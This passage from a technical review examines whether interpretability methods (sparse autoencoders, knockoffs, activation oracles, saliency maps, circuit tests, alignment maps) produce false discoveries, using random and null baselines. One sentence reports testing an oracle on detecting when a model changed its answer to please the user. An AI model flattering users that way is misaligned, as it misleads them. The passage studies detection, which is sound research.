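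The table suggests that letting isotropic directions move slightly can substantially improve some results. When they could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting directions stayed at or above 0.95, variance explained rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and the causal editing score rose from 0.56 to 0.68, but sparse probing didn't improve.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their starting directions early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. They suggest that SAEs may work mainly by combining nearly random directions efficiently, which would be a serious criticism of SAEs. But if the directions in ordinary SAEs move so little, the soft-frozen SAE resembles an ordinary one with a mild restriction, so their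 similar performance isn't surprising.

The significance tests show the same difference between baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines. On sparse probing and causal editing, they did in 39 of 48 comparisons with fully frozen baselines, but in only 2 of 12 with soft-frozen ones. With three seeds, the tests can miss real differences, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines are as good as the fully trained SAEs.

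A frozen decoder isn't a true null for auto-interpretability or sparse probing either, because both depend on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it trains normally in this baseline. The frozen encoder is a better null for these tests. It did noticeably worse on both. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

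That 30% is the study's closest equivalent to a null acceptance rate. Each feature's score was a language model's accuracy on 100 snippets, half of which activated the feature, so random guessing would exceed 0.7 less than once in 10,000 tries. Random encoder directions therefore respond to recognisable patterns in text quite often. If 90% of a trained SAE's features passed the same cut-off, the formula with $p_0 = 1$ would imply that random directions could account for about a third of the passing features. The true pass rate for trained SAEs may differ, since the study reports only their average score.

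The frozen encoder still takes a trained network's activations as input, and these contain plenty of information about the text. It can therefore test whether SAE training found the feature, but not whether the network represents the concept. Sparse probing also picks the best of 73,728 features, and some random features will separate the classes by luck. The baselines go through the same search, so they are a fairer comparison than guessing.

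### Good scores without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on their artificial activations, whose 3,200 true directions are known. They counted a direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to fire on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

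TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen baselines were again competitive with the trained SAE. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with correlated features. The others explained 77% to 89% of the variance there, but their features matched the true ones poorly.

This experiment measures missed features rather than false ones. Each SAE had 3,200 features, so if only 9% of the true directions had a close match, most of the SAE's features probably matched no true direction, unless many of them matched the same few. A study that counted each feature as a discovery would have reported many false ones despite a good reconstruction score.

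In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on real networks. They compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the 5-million-token SAE scored close to the reference on many standard tests, but only 2% of its features closely matched a reference feature. With 50 million training tokens, 29% did.

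More data didn't consistently improve the auto-interpretability score, and sometimes lowered it. Training on unusually diverse activations raised the score in 79% of comparisons, but the resulting SAEs reconstructed the activations less well.

An unmatched feature isn't necessarily false. As Ghosh and colleagues note, earlier work found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. Features may go unmatched because the same activations can be split up in many equally good ways. That would still be a problem for any study that presents a particular feature as a basic unit of the network's computation.

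### Using knockoffs to select sentiment features

None of these baselines can be used to decide which individual features to report. Enkhbayar tried to do that with knockoffs, which give each feature a synthetic twin, and selected 129 of 512 features using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The study's 10% limit on the FDR applies to the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated studies, not to the proportion among these 129 features.

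The guarantee also requires that swapping an irrelevant feature with its twin not change the joint distribution of the data, but Enkhbayar drew the twins from a Gaussian distribution, which describes SAE features poorly. SAE features are never negative, and feature 26371, the third strongest finding, is zero on all but 5.2% of inputs. A Gaussian twin with the same mean and variance is almost never exactly zero, and we can calculate from the published figures that it would be negative at least 40% of the time, so the two are easy to tell apart.

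It is hard to know how much this matters. The twins reproduce the averages, variances and correlations of the real features, and Candès and colleagues found that approximate knockoffs can work well. But two sparse features may be linked in ways that a correlation doesn't capture, such as firing together only in a few unusual reviews. An irrelevant feature linked to a relevant one like this could beat its twin more than half the time, which would make the true FDR higher than 10%.

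Researchers could settle the question with a simulation that keeps the real activations but generates artificial sentiment labels from only 50 chosen features. They could run the whole procedure on these labels, count the selected features outside the 50, and repeat this many times. Shuffling the labels would be a weaker check because no feature would then have a real effect, so it couldn't show how often irrelevant features are selected because they correlate with relevant ones.

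Three of the study's other choices affect what its results mean.

1. It used one random draw of the twins. Another draw would give different $W$ statistics, and the list of 129 would change. Repeating the analysis with 20 or more seeds would show which features are selected consistently.
2. It tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. Enkhbayar chose them without using the sentiment labels, so this choice doesn't favour false positives in itself. But it leaves out rarer features, which may be the most specific ones.
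3. A knockoff finding means that a feature adds information to the other features in the analysis. If the best sentiment feature was too rare to be among the 512, an inferior substitute for it could pass. The same substitute would count as irrelevant in an analysis that included the better feature.

### What the knockoff statistics mean

Enkhbayar also misreads negative values of $W$. A feature has a negative $W$ if its twin did better in the regression, which happens by chance half the time for irrelevant features. The five most negative features had values from −0.30 to −0.45, and Enkhbayar describes such features as misleading patterns that merely correlate with sentiment in this dataset.

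We can work out how many large losses there were. The cut-off was 0.158, and for the procedure to stop there with 129 features selected, exactly 11 features must have had a $W$ of −0.158 or below. The estimated false share is then

$$\frac{1 + 11}{129} \approx 9.3\%$$

With 12 such features it would have been just over 10%, and with 10 the procedure would have given a lower cut-off. The five "misleading" features are simply the largest of the 11 losses.

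Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the features carry sentiment information and the other 75% are noise, but some features that missed the cut-off may have real effects too weak to detect. If we leave out the 11 large losses, 203 of the unselected features had a positive $W$ and 169 did not. Irrelevant features should split about evenly, so the surplus of 34 is weak evidence that a few dozen more features are relevant. Chance alone would produce a surplus that large about 4% of the time.

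Two further figures in the study aren't evidence. One is the difference in $W$ between the selected and rejected features, which Enkhbayar reports as 1.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and takes as a sign of genuine signal. The selected features are the ones with the highest $W$, so they must differ from the rest even if there is no signal. If we drew 512 numbers from a bell curve and compared the top quarter with the others in the same way, the difference would be about 2.7 standard deviations.

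Enkhbayar also reports that the classifier was 77.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but this was measured on the sentences it was trained on. According to the main text, the regression had 1,024 inputs, one for each feature and each twin. An ordinary linear fit with that many inputs could reach roughly 70% accuracy on 4,096 sentences with random labels. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would reduce this, but accuracy on new sentences would be much better evidence.

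The knockoff analysis is still a more careful way to choose features than reading their top examples, and the 129 features probably include many with a real link to sentiment. The 10% figure is less certain, because nobody has tested it with knockoffs like these in a case where the right answers are known.

### Explanations written directly from activations

Newer tools translate activations directly into text, without a dictionary of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researcher inserts the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and adds a question in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, pairs two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description.

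These tools need null tests because a language model will nearly always produce an answer. In Heap and colleagues' study, the explainer wrote explanations even for the noise control. It described one feature as prepositions and articles that bind phrases together, but that feature scored only 0.53. The noise control as a whole stayed near 0.5, so scoring showed that the explanations were poor. An oracle's answers usually aren't scored before people read them.

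A direct test would give an oracle random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and count how often it named a definite topic. Activation oracles rescale each vector to match the size of the activation it is added to, so a small difference vector that is mostly noise ends up as large as one that carries a clear signal. The researcher would have to decide beforehand which answers count as definite, and allow the oracle to answer that a vector has no clear meaning.

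*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the closest result to a null acceptance rate. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. Each fine-tuned model had its own target word, so descriptions of the other models acted as nulls for that word. Most target words rarely appeared in descriptions of other models. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models unrelated to books.

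Such a rate would make a correct-looking answer very weak evidence. Suppose that one in 20 descriptions should mention books, and that all of those do. If 40% of the rest also mentioned books, 88% of the descriptions that did so would be wrong. The test was lenient because it counted a description if any of four samples contained the word. If the samples were independent, each would contain it about 12% of the time. The study acknowledges that these false positives help explain why the tool seemed to perform so well on the "book" and "song" models.

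Other tests gave an oracle real activations and checked whether its answers depended on them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* asked an oracle which number a model was about to give as the answer to a simple sum. The oracle gave the same numbers whatever the sum was, even for 1 + 1. The paper also tested whether the oracle could detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle scored about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5, while an ordinary probe on the same activations scored 0.77. The activations therefore contained the information, but the oracle failed to read it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes similar checks in a benchmark, such as how often an oracle gets the subject of the text completely wrong.

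An oracle's tone doesn't reveal when it is wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles that had become unable to name particular concepts after fine-tuning were usually confident when they failed. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal with any oracle. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated method was to sample 20 answers and measure how often they agreed. When the possible answers were known in advance, scoring each one directly worked better.

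Agreement between samples wouldn't catch every failure. An oracle that gives the same numbers for every sum would show perfect agreement across samples. A study would also need to compare the oracle's answers across different activations and check how much the answers agree when the input is random.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem for NLAs. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers who introduced them name confabulation, or made-up detail, as a key limitation. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they found that the rate of false claims about the input text doesn't fall during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training made the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.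 They developed a training signal that kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

An explanation can therefore be useful even if parts of it are wrong. A description of a film review might correctly identify the review as hostile but include a made-up name for an actor. A null test that scores the whole description as right or wrong would miss this difference, so researchers would do better to split each description into separate claims and measure how often each kind of claim appears when it shouldn't.

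## What do circuit discovery and attribution methods report on random networks?

Some attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output, give almost the same result for a network with random weights as for a trained one. Published circuits reproduce a model's behaviour far more closely than randomly drawn circuits do, but this is an easy comparison because only the published circuits came from a search. When researchers searched just as hard for an explanation of a random network, they found one that scored 100%.

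### Attribution maps

An attribution method for an image classifier scores each pixel and displays the scores as a map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output for an answer such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this and other methods on several networks, including Inception v3, a photo classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

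| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the answer's score to each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity to the last convolutional layer's activations | The map changed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost none |
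| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged over faded copies of the image, multiplied by the image | The map looked similar, but its signs no longer matched |

Guided Backprop still outlined the bird when every weight was random. Its maps resembled those of a simple edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients kept the outline because it multiplies the gradients by the image. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A researcher who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

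Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again, while Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned whether the test is fair, finding that the result depends on the images. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, and different models were trained to classify different objects. Guided Backprop then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so it passed the test. In a photo of a single bird, by contrast, a correct map and an edge map may look much the same.

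A method can also pass a randomisation test for a bad reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights, but suggested that randomising may simply make the gradients noisier. A map turning into noise doesn't show that the original map was right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

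### Five tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr networks, where the right circuit is known. The other four came from trained transformers:

- The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences about giving.
- The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
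- The induction circuit in a two-layer model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit in a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, between them. To run a circuit alone, they replace the values passed along every other edge. The replacements usually come from a run on a similar prompt with the key words changed, for example 1901 instead of 1973. A circuit is faithful if its score on the task is close to the full model's.

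The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. If it does, each should beat the other on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allow a margin of ten percentage points. All four circuits from trained models failed the test because they beat the full model on 3% to 24% of prompts.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task. If it doesn't, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues measured this relationship and compared it with the result after shuffling the scores. Only the induction circuit passed (p = 0.669). But passing means only that the test detected no relationship, and the induction dataset has just 40 sequences. They acknowledge that they didn't study how often the test misses a real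 relationship.

The minimality test uses null components to look for unnecessary edges in a circuit. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, assuming it contributes nothing to the task, then remove one of the path's edges and record how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times shows how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. Removing a real edge should change the score more than removing 90% of these null edges does, and the circuit fails if any edge falls significantly short.

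The induction circuit passed, while the indirect object and greater-than circuits failed. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, or about 50% from the greater-than circuit, hardly changed the circuit's faithfulness. The paper's main results report that the docstring circuit passed, but an appendix reports that it failed and that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the null edges.

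This test keeps an edge in the circuit unless there is significant evidence against it. Bonferroni's correction makes it harder to reject an edge, so irrelevant edges are more likely to stay, along with real ones. To limit false discoveries among the edges, a study would have to reverse the test and keep only edges that matter significantly more than the nulls.

The sufficiency test compares the whole circuit with 100 random ones. Each random circuit is made of random paths between the model's input and output, added until the circuit reaches a chosen size. To pass, a circuit must be more faithful than 90% of random circuits at the 5% significance level, which by our calculation means beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% the size of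 the full model. Losing to larger random circuits isn't necessarily a failure, because a large enough random circuit will often contain the whole published one.

The partial necessity test checks whether removing the published circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Researchers can draw the random circuits from the rest of the model or from the whole model. Circuits drawn from the whole model may share edges with the published one.

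| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits it beat | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against the rest of the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

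The Tracr circuits met all three strict criteria in the top rows, which suggests that a correct circuit can meet them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

However, the damage measure gave an odd result in the two GPT-2 tasks, where replacing the entire model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This may be because removing only the circuit leaves components that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by this measure alone.

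### Are random circuits too easy to beat?

Several studies from 2026 also compare circuits with random ones, and the real circuits do much better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits that track whether something is alive in four models, and evaluated them at the smallest size that reached 85% faithfulness. Random circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, so they must have recovered almost none of the models' behaviour.

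Margins this large show that not every set of edges would perform as well. But a random set of edges rarely links the relevant words to the answer, so almost any circuit that performs the task will beat it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports how many standard deviations a circuit scores above the average random circuit. That number can be very large just because the random circuits all fail in the same way, so their scores barely vary. The toolkit also offers a baseline that may be harder to beat, a circuit of the same size chosen by weight magnitude.

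The random circuits also haven't gone through the search that produced the real one. For a fairer null, researchers could run the same discovery algorithm on prompts with shuffled answers, or on a randomised network, and then test the resulting circuits on new prompts.

Comparison with random circuits also doesn't help researchers choose between two circuits that both outperform the random ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. In one group of such pairs, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other.

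### Precise scores without a null

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a different source of error, the limited number of prompts and interventions used to estimate a score. Researchers often check a score as data comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. The paper's intervals remain valid however often researchers check them and whenever they stop.

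Asiaee evaluated circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Copying a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one restored 96% to 97% of the normal behaviour on average. Even for the three-head circuit, 110 samples were enough to certify that the true average was at least 90%. But the main GPT-2 results don't include random sets of heads, so we can't tell how unusual such a score is.

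Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, choosing them in several ways. To compare the simplified and original networks, Asiaee swapped some of the kept units' activations between images and counted how often the two networks still gave the same answer.

| How the units were chosen or merged | Agreement, 10% of units swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
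|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With 10% of the units swapped, all three versions, including the random one, were certified to have at least 90% agreement. The certificate was correct, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had found the important units. With half the units swapped, another pruning method did much worse than random choice. Its agreement was 10.5%, about what we'd expect from guessing among ten digits.

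### Thousands of circuits in one small network

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

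They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as "true". The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

For example, in another of their networks, one neuron's activation is highest when exactly one input is true, lower when neither is, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes "not both" with a cut-off of 0.777, but with a cut-off of 0.987 it computes XOR, which is already the network's final answer. Both readings fit the activations, but they imply that the network solves the problem in different places.

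Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interventions to test which neurons matched its intermediate steps. In the XOR network, they found 159 perfect matches in total for two candidate algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

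Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training, though they don't report how many. These networks are an imperfect null because they do compute the gate, so a circuit that reproduces it is a true discovery about behaviour even if nothing was learned. The false discovery would be to call one interpretation *the* algorithm when thousands of others fit equally well. Comparing the circuits with random ones wouldn't reveal this error, since all 85 perfect circuits would score at least as well as any random one.

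These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

In larger networks, researchers can't try every match, so they train one. Suppose we think that a model solves the indirect object task by noting whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. We can test this with an interchange intervention:

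1. Run the model on two sentences with different name orders and save a layer's activations for both.
2. Convert the activations into new coordinates with an "alignment map", some of whose coordinates are supposed to hold the name order.
3. Copy those coordinates from one sentence to the other, convert back and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm would give with the other name order.

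Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new examples. They usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activation space.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that some activation can produce each possible answer. The map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself by using the activations to look up which inputs were involved, working out the algorithm's answer and choosing an activation that makes the network output that answer.

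The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested random networks experimentally. With a flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters all reached 100% on the indirect object task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, a random network scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Randomised networks are a good null here because a network that can't do the task isn't using an algorithm that solves it. Every random Pythia model passed, so the null acceptance rate was 100%, and the FDR formula with $p_0 = 1$ gives an estimate of at least 100%. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm.

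Restricting the map to linear functions restores much of the contrast between trained and random models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies had also sometimes found above-chance scores on random models. A linear map will also miss anything the network encodes non-linearly.

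In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the learned map on new examples that used the same names as the training examples. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, the map did badly, which also exposes the problem. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that flexible probes can memorise the label of each word.

### Inert directions that appear causal

A linear search can also find a direction that changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. The toy model near the start of this report, which follows an argument by Makelov and others, is an example. We can also work out when this happens in general.

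Suppose that a "disconnected" direction $d$ differs between two inputs by an amount $\delta$ but never affects the output. A "dormant" direction $r$, perpendicular to $d$, could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs. Now patch along a mixture of the two:

$$v = \cos\theta \, d + \sin\theta \, r$$

The inputs differ by $\delta\cos\theta$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\delta\cos\theta$ times $v$ to the activations. This moves them along the dormant direction by

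$$\delta\cos\theta\sin\theta$$

The shift is zero if we patch along $d$ or $r$ alone and largest, at $\delta/2$, for an equal mixture. The inputs differ along the disconnected direction $d$, and changes along the dormant direction $r$ affect the output. A search for directions that control the output will favour such mixtures if $\delta$ is large or the output is sensitive to $r$.

Disconnected directions are common in transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and then maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the rest of the model.

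According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and others objected that such an explanation can misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and others replied that it still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because patching can change the behaviour predictably even if the unpatched model computes its answer in a different way.

Random directions would not have revealed the error. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with $d$ and with $r$, so patching along it shifts the dormant direction by roughly $\delta/3{,}072$, about 1,500 times less than patching along the best mixture does. Nearly all random directions would fail, so the estimated false discovery rate would be close to zero.

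Running the same search on a null might have caught this error. Researchers could choose a property that is encoded in the activations but that the model doesn't use for this task, then train a direction to make the output depend on it. If they succeeded, this would show that the search can create a causal effect where the model has none. They can also check a direction by splitting it into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't, then patching along each separately. If the patch works only along the combined direction, the effect probably comes from a dormant pathway.

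## If a pipeline rejects every null, are its findings true?

A pipeline's findings can be false even if it rejects every null. For example, nearly all random directions would fail the previous section's patching test, but a direction that passes may still play no part in the model's own computation. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a pipeline for SAE features rejected every null, but an ablation test supported fewer than half of the accepted features that the test could evaluate.

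### Three acceptance rates

The study distinguishes between two kinds of test. A descriptive test checks the property that made a candidate interesting, such as an SAE feature firing mostly before a particular word. A consequence test checks something that should follow if the claim is true, for instance that the model predicts the word less well without the feature. The study then defines three rates:

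- The null acceptance rate is the share of nulls that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known real candidates that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

A descriptive test may not be enough, as an example from physics shows. One study tested whether simplified versions of chaotic systems predict their own future. A simplification that replaces every state with zero passes this test, because zero always follows zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, and numerical errors caused the five failures. The study then also required simplifications to preserve chosen measurements of the original system, and this second test rejected the all-zero simplification on all 129. On artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together accepted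 all 24 correct simplifications and none of 72 nulls.

### How hard were the nulls to reject?

For the SAE experiment, the study trained one SAE on each of two layers of Pythia-160M and two layers of Pythia-410M. A feature's "concept" was the token whose frequency increased most, relative to its usual frequency, immediately after the positions where the feature fired. This relative increase was the feature's enrichment. A feature passed if its concept was more than four times as common there as usual.

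In each of the four settings, the study tested a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a feature and a near-dead feature. None of these 16 nulls passed, but 16 is a small sample. Even if the nulls were exchangeable with irrelevant features, a true pass rate of 17% would produce no passes about 5% of the time. Of the 11,068 features the study could score, 4,490 passed, so a 17% pass rate among irrelevant features could account for up to 42% of those passes.

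The nulls were also much too easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features from which the study made its noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. Part of the reason may be that the nulls fired too often. The study counted the random, scrambled and noisy directions as active wherever the activations had any positive component along them. A direction that is active on half of all tokens can't have an enrichment above 2, even if it is active before every occurrence of its concept, so it could never pass a threshold of 4. The real features fired on only about 0.5% of tokens on average, which allows an enrichment of about 200. A fairer null would have a firing threshold that made it fire as rarely as the real features.

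The study acknowledges that its nulls test little. In an earlier run that defined concepts differently, one of the noisy copies did pass, with an enrichment of 69.

### What ablation found

The study took the 150 most enriched features from each setting and ablated them on separate text. For each feature, it measured how much the model's prediction error rose where the concept came next ($\Delta L_C$) and elsewhere ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). It counted the feature as supported if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and

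$$\frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96$$

It could evaluate 405 of the 600 features. Most of the others had concepts that were too rare in the separate text. The table compares the 405 features with activity-matched controls from the same layer and with positive controls, which were directions calculated to influence the prediction of the concept. Ablating a positive control should harm predictions of the concept more than other predictions. The last column gives the share of positive controls for which it harmed them less.

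| Model and layer | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |
| All four | 45% | 0.5% | | |

The large gap between features and matched controls shows that enrichment is informative about what a feature does. But 55% of the features failed the ablation test, though the pipeline's rejection of all 16 nulls might have led a reader to expect nearly every feature to pass.

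### Why 55% is not a false discovery rate

The 55% would be the share of false discoveries only if every feature that failed the ablation test lacked the claimed effect. The test can miss real effects, so we need to know how often it does.

In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the features. If it also detects 90% of the features that have the effect, about 44% of all features have it. But the positive controls were directions chosen for their influence on the prediction, so they are probably easier to detect than ordinary features. If the test detects only half of the features that have the effect, 80% of all features have it.

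In the Pythia-410M settings, we can't even make this rough calculation, because ablating the positive controls often had the wrong effect.

Whether a finding counts as true also depends on the intervention used to test it. The study activated each feature where it is normally silent and checked whether this helped the model predict the concept. This test supported 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Only 30% of the features failed both tests, and even those may be true discoveries if the claim is only that they tend to fire before a certain word. However, the activation test wasn't planned in advance or run on matched controls, so we don't know how many irrelevant features would pass it.

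### When a descriptive test accepts nulls

The same study also tested whether a linear mapping correctly translates one model's activations into another's. Its descriptive test accepted a mapping if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. One score measured how well the mapping predicted the second model's activations on new text, and the other was CKA, the measure of overall similarity. Across four pairs of Pythia models, the test accepted 12 of 20 nulls.

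CKA caused most of these errors because it doesn't depend on the proposed mapping, as the earlier example of rotated mappings showed. More data can't fix this. In the consequence test, the researchers changed the first model's activations at one position, translated the change through the mapping and applied it to the second model. They then compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test accepted the genuine mapping in all four pairs and rejected every null.

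The null acceptance rate depended heavily on the kind of null. One of the five kinds replaced the second model with a randomly initialised one. The descriptive test rejected every null of this kind but accepted 12 of the 16 others (75%). A study that used only randomly initialised models as nulls would have reported a null acceptance rate of zero.

### Why association doesn't determine the effect of an intervention

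Researchers often choose features by how they behave on ordinary text and then use them for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that evidence from ordinary text does not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Their argument works even with two prompts and two activations:

1. Record the activations and output for each prompt. Suppose that the activations $(x_1, x_2)$ are (0, 0) for one prompt and (1, 0) for the other, and the outputs are 0 and 1.
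2. Find a direction along which the activations never varied. Here, $x_2$ was always zero.
3. Write down several rules that fit the data but treat this direction differently. For example, $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ all give the right outputs.
4. Calculate any statistic from the recorded data, such as a correlation, a probe's weights or a p-value. It is the same whichever rule the network follows.
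5. Now steer the network by adding 1 to $x_2$. The output changes by 0, +5 or −5, depending on the rule.

We could replace the 5 with any number, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Adding prompts helps only if their activations vary along the direction we want to steer along.

The proof applies whenever an intervention's average change lies at least partly outside the directions in which the activations vary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a typical steering vector lay almost entirely outside those directions. But this is largely because they analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. A large and varied sample of text would cover many more.

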